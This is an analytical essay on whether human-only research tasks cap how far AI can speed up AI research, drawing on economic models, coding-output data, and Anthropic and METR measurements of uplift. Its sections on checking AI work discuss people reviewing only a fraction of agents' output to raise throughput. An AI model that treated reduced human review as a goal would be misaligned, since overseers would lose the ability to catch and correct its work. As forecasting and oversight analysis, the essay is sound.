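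Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They say the first has better data, but that if it were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it did. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because they defined research compute as a fixed fraction of training compute. Training compute is therefore part of the quantity they were trying to explain, and adding it to the regression was bound to change the result.

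The same assumption causes a worse problem in the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company could run the same number of frontier-size experiments every year, and experiments per employee would change only when headcount did. The second regression therefore tests only whether companies had fewer employees when labour was expensive relative to chips, among years with similar training runs. They didn't, but companies that were raising money and hiring as fast as they could might not have cut back whatever the elasticity was. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

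Denain and Wu's figures suggest a very different ratio, with OpenAI spending about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final runs in 2024. Part of the gap must come from what each source counts as training. A wrong but constant ratio would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but nobody has published how the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024.

### What this means for human-only tasks

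Whitfill and Wu asked whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion once AI could replace human researchers perfectly. In their model, if compute and labour are substitutes, AI progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips as long as φ + λ is above one, where φ measures how much old ideas help with new ones and λ allows for duplicated effort. If compute and labour are complements, φ alone must be above one. A constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

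This model has no human-only tasks, so neither of its results can confirm or refute the cost disease argument. Both results also rest on the assumption that AI did no research before 2025, so all the labour is human and all the compute is for experiments. A high elasticity would still be relevant because it would suggest that a company short of people could partly make up for the shortage by running more experiments. But the estimate is an average over all employees, and compute might easily replace an engineer who tunes settings by hand while being unable to replace the person who decides which model to build.

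A low elasticity would make things worse for a company that had automated much of its research. People for the human-only tasks and chips for the experiments would both be scarce, and cheap AI labour would not ease either shortage.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, still cited the 2025 study as the existing evidence on this question and called its findings inconclusive. They want companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would remove the guesswork about prices, but they admit that this is expensive. Using AI labour in place of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

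It would be hard to distinguish the rival estimates using the survey. The next table assumes that labour and experiment compute each take half of a research budget. It shows research output, as a multiple of its starting level, when a company adds researchers but no compute.

| Labour–compute elasticity | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
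| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

To tell an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 from one of 2.58, a manager would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 47% gain by instinct. A tenfold change would make the difference clear. No company can hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment, but it could give some teams ten times as much AI labour. This would also measure the cost disease more directly than any estimate so far. If extra AI labour helped a team much less than the same amount of extra human labour, the difference would roughly measure how much the human-only tasks limit the team.

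## Are the tasks of AI research strong complements?

Nobody has measured σ for AI research. The values in the models come mostly from studies of how firms across the whole economy substitute machines for workers. There is good indirect evidence that research tasks are complements, at least over a year or two, but much weaker evidence that they are strong complements. The difference matters as long as people still do some of the tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, output can reach at most 27 times that of the unaided team if σ = 0.3, and 367 times if σ = 0.61.

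### Where the numbers come from

Jones and Tonetti based their 0.3 on a 2022 meta-analysis of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Other recent studies they cite put it at 0.4 to 0.5, or 0.5 to 0.7. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of AI automation and the world economy, uses similar evidence to arrive at 0.61. It converts both ends of a review's range for the long-run elasticity, 0.45 to 0.87, to ρ and uses a value near the middle. Averaging the two elasticities directly would have given 0.66, and raised the ceiling at 90% automation from 367 times to about 870.

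Part of the gap between 0.3 and 0.61 comes from what each model counts as substitution. When machines get cheaper, firms buy more of them for jobs that machines already do and also give machines jobs that people used to do. A capital–labour elasticity measured over many years includes both responses, but σ should include only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the capital–labour estimates as an upper bound on σ, whereas *GATE* uses them as σ itself. Tadepalli's baseline is also 0.61, but the automated share in that model already accounts for AI taking over new tasks. The model may therefore count some of the same substitution twice, which would make 0.61 too high.

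Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5 for producing goods and call the value standard in the literature. For research, they instead average the logarithms of the effort on each task, which amounts to σ = 1. Tasks in their model are therefore complements in producing goods, but research has no cost disease. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could take off used a σ of about 0.67. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, shows results for values as low as 1/6, which it calls extremely strong complementarity.

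Jones and Tonetti have no separate σ for research. Laboratories in their model buy the same final good as everyone else, so they have the same σ as the whole economy. This is convenient for a growth model but is weak evidence about a company where nearly all the work is thinking and computing. Whitfill and Wu studied AI companies, but they estimated how well compute replaces staff, which is a different quantity, and their estimates ranged from about zero to 2.6.

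### Steps that nobody can skip

The usual argument for a low σ is that a project can't leave out any of its essential steps. The best-known version of this idea is Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Kremer's model multiplies the chances that workers do each task properly. If a training run has ten steps, nine of which go right 99% of the time and one only half the time, the run succeeds about 46% of the time. If AI made the nine good steps flawless, the run would succeed 50% of the time.

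Jones and Tonetti call their tasks "weak links" in Kremer's sense, but multiplying task outputs gives only σ = 1, which is not strong complementarity. Kremer's O-ring model limits output because a step's chance of success can't exceed 100%. Once nine of ten steps are reliable, more effort on them can't make up for a weak tenth. The model also allows only one attempt. If a team can make five independent attempts and tell which one worked, a 50% chance of success becomes 97%. Small experiments can be retried this way, but a three-month training run mostly can't. The O-ring argument is therefore strongest for the largest and most expensive steps of AI research.

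Charles Jones's comparison of old and new computers also suggests that tasks are complements, since 100 million times the computing power has not made people 100 million times as productive. In the published essay, which Conversable Economist quotes, he adds that many earlier inventions automated parts of research by improving scientific instruments, and that apparently none of them changed America's long-run growth rate.

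This observation rules out easy substitution, but it is little help in distinguishing σ = 0.3 from σ = 1. Suppose computers start with 3% of national income, roughly their share today, and nothing else changes. Then 100 million times as much computing raises output by about 1% at σ = 0.3, 3% at σ = 0.5 and 74% at σ = 1. Spread over fifty years, the 74% increase is about 1.1% a year, which is not wildly out of line with actual growth. Of these values, only σ = 2 gives an absurd result, with output rising some 90,000-fold.

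Jones and Tonetti have better evidence in computers' share of income. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. A falling share as computing gets cheaper points to an elasticity below one. But if computing became a hundred times cheaper over that period and computers kept doing the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut their share to under 0.2%. A fall to 3.0% would imply an elasticity of about 0.92.

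Their model can explain the difference, because computers also took over more tasks, which pushes the share back up. That is probably what happened. But then we can't determine σ from the share unless we know how fast automation spread, and their measure of that is ChatGPT's estimate.

### What happened when code became cheap

Programming offers a more recent test, since AI has made writing code much faster but has changed the work around it less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share later reversed didn't rise.

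The title suggests that review is the next bottleneck, but a doubling of code evidently didn't overwhelm it, at least as measured by reversals. This evidence has weaknesses, because developers told to double a number can split their work into smaller pieces, and people reverse only the mistakes they notice.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured output closer to a finished product. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Downloads are weak evidence about σ, since they depend on how much software people want. The smaller rise in releases looks like a clear case of complements, with plenty of code waiting for testing, design and decisions about what to build.

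The strength of the complementarity depends on coding's initial share of the cost of software. The next table treats a release as made from code and other inputs, and holds the other inputs constant. For each σ, it gives the cost share that coding must have had for 2.8 times as much code to produce 1.3 times as many releases. The last column extends the calculation to ten times as much code.

| σ | Coding's share of cost that fits the data | Releases with ten times as much code |
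|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.48 times |
| 0.67 | 31% | 1.60 times |
| 1 | 25% | 1.80 times |
| 2 | 21% | 2.10 times |

Every row fits the 2026 result exactly, including the row where code and other work are substitutes. If coding was half the cost of making software, the result implies strong complements, and if it was a quarter, the result implies σ = 1. The rows imply different numbers of releases only when code becomes much more abundant still. At σ = 0.3, even infinite code would bring only 1.35 times as many releases, whereas above σ = 1 releases could grow without limit.

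Scientists report a similar backlog in *AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026). The study combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day. They say it saves them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying AI output, and a drift toward safer questions.

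If hypotheses and tests were good substitutes, a scientist with ten times as many hypotheses would test only the most promising ones and learn more from each test. The backlog alone doesn't show that they are poor substitutes, since a scientist who picks well also leaves most ideas untested. The drift toward safer questions is stronger evidence, because it suggests that extra ideas aren't making the tests more informative. But this evidence comes from survey answers about how work feels, and Codreanu and colleagues locate the new bottleneck mainly in physical experiments and validation. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also describes experimental validation as expensive and slow.

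AI research runs its tests on chips rather than in a wet laboratory, so the equivalent backlog would be ideas waiting for experiment compute, which hiring more people wouldn't clear. The Google evidence on time spent on verification carries over best. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validation of AI-generated ideas as the most pressing question for science funders, and computer science has this problem too.

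### When the method changes

All of this evidence comes from people doing roughly the same work as before with one cheap input. Given time, they may find ways of working that use more of it. Coey (2025) objects to cost disease arguments in general on these grounds, because innovation can make inputs more substitutable, and the more expensive an activity with slow productivity growth becomes, the more someone gains by inventing a replacement. Coey uses Baumol's own example of the string quartet. Few people who want to hear a quartet now hire one, because recordings are a decent substitute, and Baumol conceded in 1967 that the mass media had created something close to live performance at far higher productivity.

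A company doing AI research could make up for a shortage of good judgement by generating thousands of ideas, testing them in small experiments, and having a program score the results. The number of ideas it would need depends on how much better an expert's ideas are. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and an expert's ideas are on average two standard deviations better than an AI's. The best of about 30 AI ideas then matches a typical expert idea. If the expert's ideas are three standard deviations better, it takes about 450 AI ideas, and at four it takes nearly 20,000.

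Searching through many AI ideas can easily replace slightly better judgement, but it can hardly replace much better judgement. Search is a better substitute if the occasional AI idea is far better than a bell curve would predict. In either case, someone has to run the tests. Twenty thousand small experiments use a lot of chip time, and small experiments may not reveal which ideas work at full scale. Search also needs a score that a machine can compute, which exists for the speed of a piece of software but not for whether a new safety evaluation measures the right thing.

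When a new method lets AI do something that only people could do before, the automated share of tasks rises, but σ can stay the same. Tasks can therefore be strong complements while methods change quickly. Strong complementarity even makes new methods more valuable because, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* notes, automating the last tasks is worth far more than automating the early ones. At σ = 0.5, automating one more percentage point of tasks raises the ceiling by 4% when AI does half of them, and quadruples it when AI does 98%.

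Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is right about the human cost disease, and it is the same as saying that α has reached 100%. But other weak links could remain, and Bayesian Investor expects that some, including energy, will.

Coey also objects to how the models treat the remaining human tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person does each task, but in practice people and AI often work on a task together. A researcher choosing the next experiment might have AI summarise every earlier result and predict the outcome of each option. If such help made people twice as good at the tasks they keep, the ceiling would double at any value of σ. This seems a real omission, and it makes the ceilings too low. How much too low depends on whether AI's help with judgement keeps improving or soon stops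 improving.

### Months or decades

Economists usually find that capital and labour replace each other more easily over long periods, since factories take years to rebuild. Kemnitz and Knoblach (2020), in *Endogenous Sigma-Augmenting Technological Change*, cite growing evidence that the American capital–labour elasticity of substitution is also rising over time, and build a model in which research and development causes the rise. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, finds that the elasticity between labour and these kinds of capital is below one but increasing.

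This evidence is weaker than it looks when applied to the cost disease. A rising capital–labour elasticity may only mean that firms now automate new tasks faster, which a task model represents as a rising α. The question of an intelligence explosion concerns months or a few years, so the relevant σ is the short-run one, which is probably below *GATE*'s long-run range.

Calendar time may be a poor guide to how quickly AI research can reorganise, though. Firms took decades to reorganise around electric motors partly because people had to invent the new layouts and build new plants. A software laboratory has no plant to rebuild, and if AI does the inventing, the laboratory could change its methods several times in a year. That depends on whether AI can redesign research, and nobody has good evidence on that.

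### Which list of tasks?

Any estimate of σ depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. The tasks in Korinek and Suh's model are "atomistic", far smaller than the entries in official job descriptions. They give the example of an economist's task of teaching theories of economics, which breaks down into recalling the theories, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and many other steps. At that level almost every step is essential, so σ should be low.

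A company can improve its next model through better data, a better design or a better training method, and a gain from one makes up fairly well for the lack of a gain from another. These routes are closer to substitutes, while the steps within each route are complements, so no single elasticity of substitution (σ) describes both.

This changes the ceiling a great deal. Suppose people must do half the tasks on one route and 5% on another, and σ is 0.5 within each. A team that puts everyone on the first route can reach at most 4 times its unaided output, while a team that puts everyone on the second can reach 400 times. Averaging the two routes would give a human share of 27.5% and a ceiling of 13 times, but the team can work only on the second route for as long as it keeps yielding improvements. That route may soon stop yielding them, which is how one of Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurts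 would end.

The automated share, α, also has to come from the same list of tasks as σ. A tenfold ceiling can mean that AI does 90% of the tasks on a fine list with σ = 0, or 68% of those on a coarser list with σ = 0.5, and both can correctly describe the same team. Combining the 90% from the fine list with the 0.5 from the coarse one gives a hundredfold ceiling, ten times too high. Models of AI research risk this error because they take α from benchmarks of software tasks and σ from data on factories and offices.

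### Ceilings that look too low

Some people reject a low σ because they find its implications hard to believe. At σ = 0, unlimited AI labour on 90% of research tasks speeds a team up only tenfold. Davidson chose values for his 2023 model partly by asking what would happen if someone copied the smartest human minds and ran billions of them at a hundred times normal speed. He thought this would speed up research a lot but raise the output of ordinary goods and services much less. In his model, bottlenecks therefore limit research less than they limit the economy.

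That is a reasonable argument for giving research a higher σ than the economy, which Jones and Tonetti's model can't do. But it is weak evidence about human-only tasks, because copies of the smartest minds could do every human task, including choosing experiments, which leaves only equipment as a bottleneck. To test σ, one would have to imagine billions of fast workers who are very bad at a tenth of the job, and intuitions about that case are much less clear.

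An opposing intuition comes from Tadepalli, who found it implausible that any number of first-year students could outdo Alec Radford. This is a reason to expect a lot of ordinary work to be a poor substitute for a little excellent work. Neither intuition provides a numerical estimate of substitutability.

### New work for people

Automation also creates work, because somebody has to tell the AI systems what to do and check what they did. If that work falls to people, the human-only share might stop shrinking or even grow. *GATE* assumes a fixed set of tasks and lists the possible appearance of new ones among its limitations. Jones and Tonetti point out that an extra task raises output in models where tasks are substitutes, because it adds an option, but can easily lower output in models where they are complements, because it adds one more thing that has to get done.

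Korinek and Suh doubt that the tasks are really new. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, stating it, judging the result and perhaps trying again, all of which people did long before AI. On this view, supervising AI draws on the old tasks of instruction and judgement, which AI will take over when it learns to judge.

The amount of checking grows with the amount of AI work, which the fixed list doesn't account for. If one AI researcher's daily output takes a person 15 minutes to check, one person can check 32 AI researchers in an eight-hour day, and a team of 100 can oversee 3,200 if it does nothing else. In the earlier example, AI does 90% of the tasks, σ is 0.5 and the ceiling is 100 times the unaided output. With checking included, the team does best with about 2,000 AI researchers, 61 people checking their work and 39 on the other human-only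 tasks. Output then peaks at about 15 times the unaided level, and adding more chips doesn't raise it. Even if AI did everything except the checking, output couldn't exceed 32 times the unaided level.

On these assumptions, having to check the work limits the team more than most of the disputed differences in σ do. But people don't have to check everything, and if they check one piece of work in ten, the peak rises from 15 to about 44 times. The doubled code output that He and colleagues studied suggests that reviewers can handle somewhat more work without letting more bad changes through. The strength of this argument depends on how far a company trusts unchecked AI work, and that trust can change much faster than the number of researchers.

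### What would measure σ

According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, Barnett used the shift to remote work during Covid to get a rough idea of how well remote and in-person tasks substitute for each other. Barnett used an AI model to classify about 34% of tasks as ones that people can do remotely, and treated these as roughly the tasks that AI could automate. Barnett's optimistic elasticity of substitution was 10 and the pessimistic one was 0.5. With a thousand times as many remote workers, output rises about 300-fold at the optimistic value and between 1.5 and 3 times at the pessimistic one.

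Such a wide range settles very little. The pandemic also tested whether offices could do the same tasks in a different place, such as by moving meetings online, whereas σ concerns whether more of one task makes up for less of another.

For AI research the most direct test would be to give randomly chosen teams much more AI labour, as Cunningham and colleagues propose for labour and compute in general. Several details would decide whether such a test could recover σ:

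- **At least two sizes of increase.** The software figures fit any σ because they show one increase. Teams with ten times and a hundred times as much AI labour would show whether the gains were running out.
- **Spending records.** The experimenters need the share of each team's costs that went to AI labour at the start, since the same gain implies a different σ at a different share.
- **A record of who does what.** If AI takes on new tasks during the test, part of the gain comes from a higher automated share. A log of tasks before and after would separate the two.
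- **Extra labour, with none taken away.** Researchers who lose their AI tools go back to doing the tasks themselves, so the loss shows how well people replace AI and says little about σ.

A test lasting a few weeks would measure σ for current ways of working, while a six-month test would also include some changes in method. A large difference between the two estimates would support Coey's view that companies can build substitutability.

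The hardest part of estimating σ is measuring research output. Counting pull requests or papers gives too much weight to tasks that AI has made easy. A cleaner measure is progress on a fixed problem with an automatic score, such as reducing the computation needed to train a small model to a given standard. But automated search over many candidates works best on such problems, so this measure would probably give a σ near the top of the true range. A low σ would therefore be strong evidence for the cost disease argument, while a high σ would leave open whether the argument holds for research that no program can score.

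## How much do human tasks limit AI companies' research today?

Anthropic's engineers add about eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024, but a researcher's output has probably risen only two to three times, and the company's overall rate of progress somewhat less than twofold. Researchers' output seems to have grown less than the amount of code mostly because people still have to do the tasks that AI does badly. Overall progress seems to have sped up less than researchers' output mostly because research also needs chips. Human tasks therefore already greatly reduce how much AI speeds up research. Progress is still faster than it was, though, and AI is getting better at some of the tasks that researchers expected to keep doing themselves.

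Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself or from outsiders it let in, so it may not hold for other laboratories.

### From code to research

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. The figure is for the lines of code that a typical engineer merges into the company's shared codebase each day. Favaro and Clark say it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

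Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and the extra code also tends to be worth less than the old code. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not spent that time on it, so it presumably didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's work.

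In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher and the first author of its time horizon study, tried to estimate what eight times as much code implies for uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. The assumptions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median answer he got from people he asked. AI speeds up the coding and nothing else. Researchers then divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. If c is the share of time they used to spend coding and g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, uplift is

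U = [c · g^(σ − 1) + 1 − c]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else a researcher does. If σ is below one, U approaches the ceiling for a team that has automated a share c of its tasks as coding becomes infinitely fast.

Outsiders don't know g, but they do know how much code output has risen. That rise, M, is the speed-up per hour multiplied by the change in hours spent coding, which works out as

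M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

With M fixed at 8, each value of σ implies one value of g and one value of U. At σ = 1, researchers still spend half their time coding. They produce eight times the code and the same amount of other work, so research output rises by a factor of 2.83, the geometric mean of 8 and 1. At σ = 0.5, they cut coding to 17% of their time, still produce eight times the code, and do 1.66 times as much other work. Research output then rises by a factor of 2.75, the harmonic mean of 8 and 1.66.

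The last column of the table uses the same formulas to show what would happen if AI made coding twice as fast again.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Other work, against before | Uplift | Further gain if coding speed doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 1.93 | 2.56 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 1.66 | 2.75 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 1.36 | 2.80 | 23% |
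| 1 | 8 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 0.60 | 2.86 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 0.34 | 2.91 | 83% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 0.10 | 3.07 | 96% |

Today's uplift hardly depends on σ. Kwa shows that this is close to a coincidence, because the effect of σ cancels out when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, and the eightfold rise so far is near that. Future gains depend on σ a great deal. At σ = 0.3, coding agents already provide almost all the uplift they can, while at σ = 1 each improvement still adds a lot.

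### A lower limit on the elasticity

Kwa's calculation also gives a lower limit on σ, which nobody else has offered for AI research. At σ = 0, a researcher who used to spend half the time coding could never use more than twice the code, so an eightfold rise is impossible. At σ = 0.3, an hour of coding would have to produce 114 times as much code, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds both figures implausible. If coding has sped up less than 23-fold and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, σ is at least 0.5.

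This limit depends on the accuracy of the eightfold figure. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who commented on a draft, suspects that AI code is about 1.5 times as wordy and that much of the extra code is nearly worthless, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code. In that case, σ = 0.3 fits easily, with coding about five times as fast and taking 24% of researchers' time. Uplift would be between about 1.5 and 1.8 for any σ from 0.3 to 2. The note is therefore decent evidence against fixed proportions, but weaker evidence against Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3.

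Kwa also considers that AI may write wordier code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.83, the increase in code falls from 8 times to 4.4 times, and uplift is around 2. But code output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem to be much wordier, so most of the later rise is probably real.

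He also considers the case where AI speeds up unimportant code far more than important code, which gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. Overall, he estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The uplift would be higher if AI also helps with other work, since making the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast raises the σ = 1 result from 2.83 to 3.22.

The most fragile assumption may be that researchers use the hours they save productively. If they did only as much other work as before, eight times the code would bring an uplift of 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 1.3 at σ = 0.3. If tasks are strong complements, a team could keep most of its present gain or very little of it, depending on what people now do with their time.

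### Where the saved hours go

People at AI companies spend part of their time supervising AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produce would take half the working week.

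With twice as many agents, staff would then spend the whole week reading, so they don't read everything. They build tools that show them what the agents are doing, and they monitor groups of agents instead of single pieces of work. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which the team's peak output tripled when people checked one piece of AI work in ten. How much Anthropic gains from extra agents now depends largely on how much unread work it will accept.

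*The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites another figure from the same study, that an agent in an interactive session spends 80% of the time idle, waiting for a person. Infinitely fast AI would therefore shorten such a session by at most a fifth, so agents' working speed is no longer what limits these sessions. The waiting may matter less than the 80% suggests, because the person may be answering another agent in the meantime and an idle agent costs little. If the six hours of agent time include the waiting, the agents do only about 1.2 hours of work for each human hour.

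Favaro and Clark give the example of code review at Anthropic, where human review became a new bottleneck as engineers merged more code. They describe this as a sign of Amdahl's law. Anthropic responded by having an automated reviewer read every proposed change. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. It reduces the human reviewers' load without replacing them. Employees also come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

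Hiring has shifted as the cost disease predicts. According to Dominguez, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. If AI does what junior staff used to do, a company will want more people to choose and check the work. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* that staff also spend more time in meetings. Meetings could be another human task that grows as AI does more, but Anthropic has also hired very fast, and large companies hold more meetings.

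### How much of the work does AI lead?

A year earlier, people were still closely involved in most of the work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on taste for themselves, and gains were smallest in design and planning.

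The fourfold gain mentioned earlier was the median estimate of 130 research staff in March 2026. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower, and there are good reasons to discount the estimate. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

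Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a measure that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. Favaro and Wright rated how far AI had automated each of the 378 task categories mentioned earlier, weighted by staff time. They found, as earlier sections noted, that AI completed 26% of the work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's shorter term for this is that Claude "leads" the work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

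The 26% figure is a poor value for the automated share, α, in the ceiling formula because the resulting ceilings appear too low. A team that has automated 26% of its tasks and does the rest without any help can work at most 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 2.2 times as fast at σ = 0.61. Both figures are below Kwa's estimate of the uplift that Anthropic's researchers already had in the second quarter. For March, when AI led 1% of the work, the formula gives a ceiling of 1.02 or 1.03, yet code output per person in that quarter was nearly six times its old level.

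So most of the uplift so far must come from AI helping with tasks that people still lead. The ceiling formula leaves out this kind of help, as Coey objected, and that omission clearly matters at Anthropic. Until AI leads most of the work, the published share shows the trend better than it shows how close the company is to any limit.

Anthropic's figure also depends on how tasks are weighted. When AI takes over a task, people spend less time on it. In Kwa's calculation at σ = 0.5, coding falls from 50% of a researcher's time to 17%. An index weighted by current time would count coding as about a sixth of the work, while one weighted by time before AI would count it as half and make the same company look much more automated. To compare the figure with a model, outsiders would need to know which weights Anthropic used, and preferably the rating of each category.

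For OpenAI, the closest figure is the hundredfold rise, mentioned earlier, in the share of its research compute going to internal coding models. This shows that use grew very quickly, but not how much of the research work AI does. The share could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%. It also measures input, so it would keep rising even if the extra agents spent their time waiting for people.

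### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic's figures describe how its staff work, while METR's November assessment examined how fast the company's models improve as a result. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

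The main measurement is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic maintains for its own models. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The headline figure of about two is a judgement that takes all of this into account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most of the METR staff involved held this view.

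METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in progress (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast overall, AI assistance alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

Comparing this with Kwa's estimate requires allowing for chips. Research needs chips for experiments as well as labour, so making every researcher 2.5 times as fast makes progress less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which progress depends on labour speed to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. By this rule, a 2.5-fold labour speedup makes progress 1.66 times as fast, very close to METR's figure.

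The match is partly luck. Nobody knows the right exponent, and estimates of the uplift that would double the pace of progress vary widely. Greenblatt's rule implies about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five. Anthropic had put it at roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times if staff were right that they had become four times as productive. Under the same kind of rule, these estimates imply that an uplift of 2.5 would make progress 1.7, 1.5 or 1.2 times as fast. METR's result is more consistent with the first two.

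The public can't check much of this because of the redactions mentioned earlier. By METR's account, Anthropic wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In Brinsa's example of what such gaps can hide, Anthropic's public August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk.

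METR's assessment of human bottlenecks seems to conflict with Anthropic's own account. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, but Mowshowitz reads METR as having observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. Lorica describes METR's finding more narrowly, as no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

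Both can be right. In the earlier example of a team of 100, people were already the scarce input when 10,000 AI researchers had raised output 55-fold, but output could still nearly double. A bottleneck reduces the value of each improvement in AI long before it stops progress. METR's forecast does require AI to keep spreading into new tasks, unless coding can substitute for other work more easily than the cost disease argument assumes. At σ = 0.5, infinitely fast coding could raise Kwa's uplift from 2.75 to no more than 4, which by Greenblatt's rule would raise progress from about 1.7 to about 2.1 times the old pace. If Anthropic's progress reaches three or four times the old pace with no more chips than before, faster coding can't explain it at that elasticity.

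AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic see "signs of life". METR found that the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers, according to Globaia, an organisation that summarised the assessment. The index is also made up of well-specified tasks, so models could improve rapidly on those while their judgement about what to work on improved more slowly.

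### Are the remaining human tasks fixed?

Favaro and Clark write that people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising when an approach is a dead end. They consider the possibility that AI never learns this research taste, but they also think AI may acquire it eventually, as it has other skills it once lacked.

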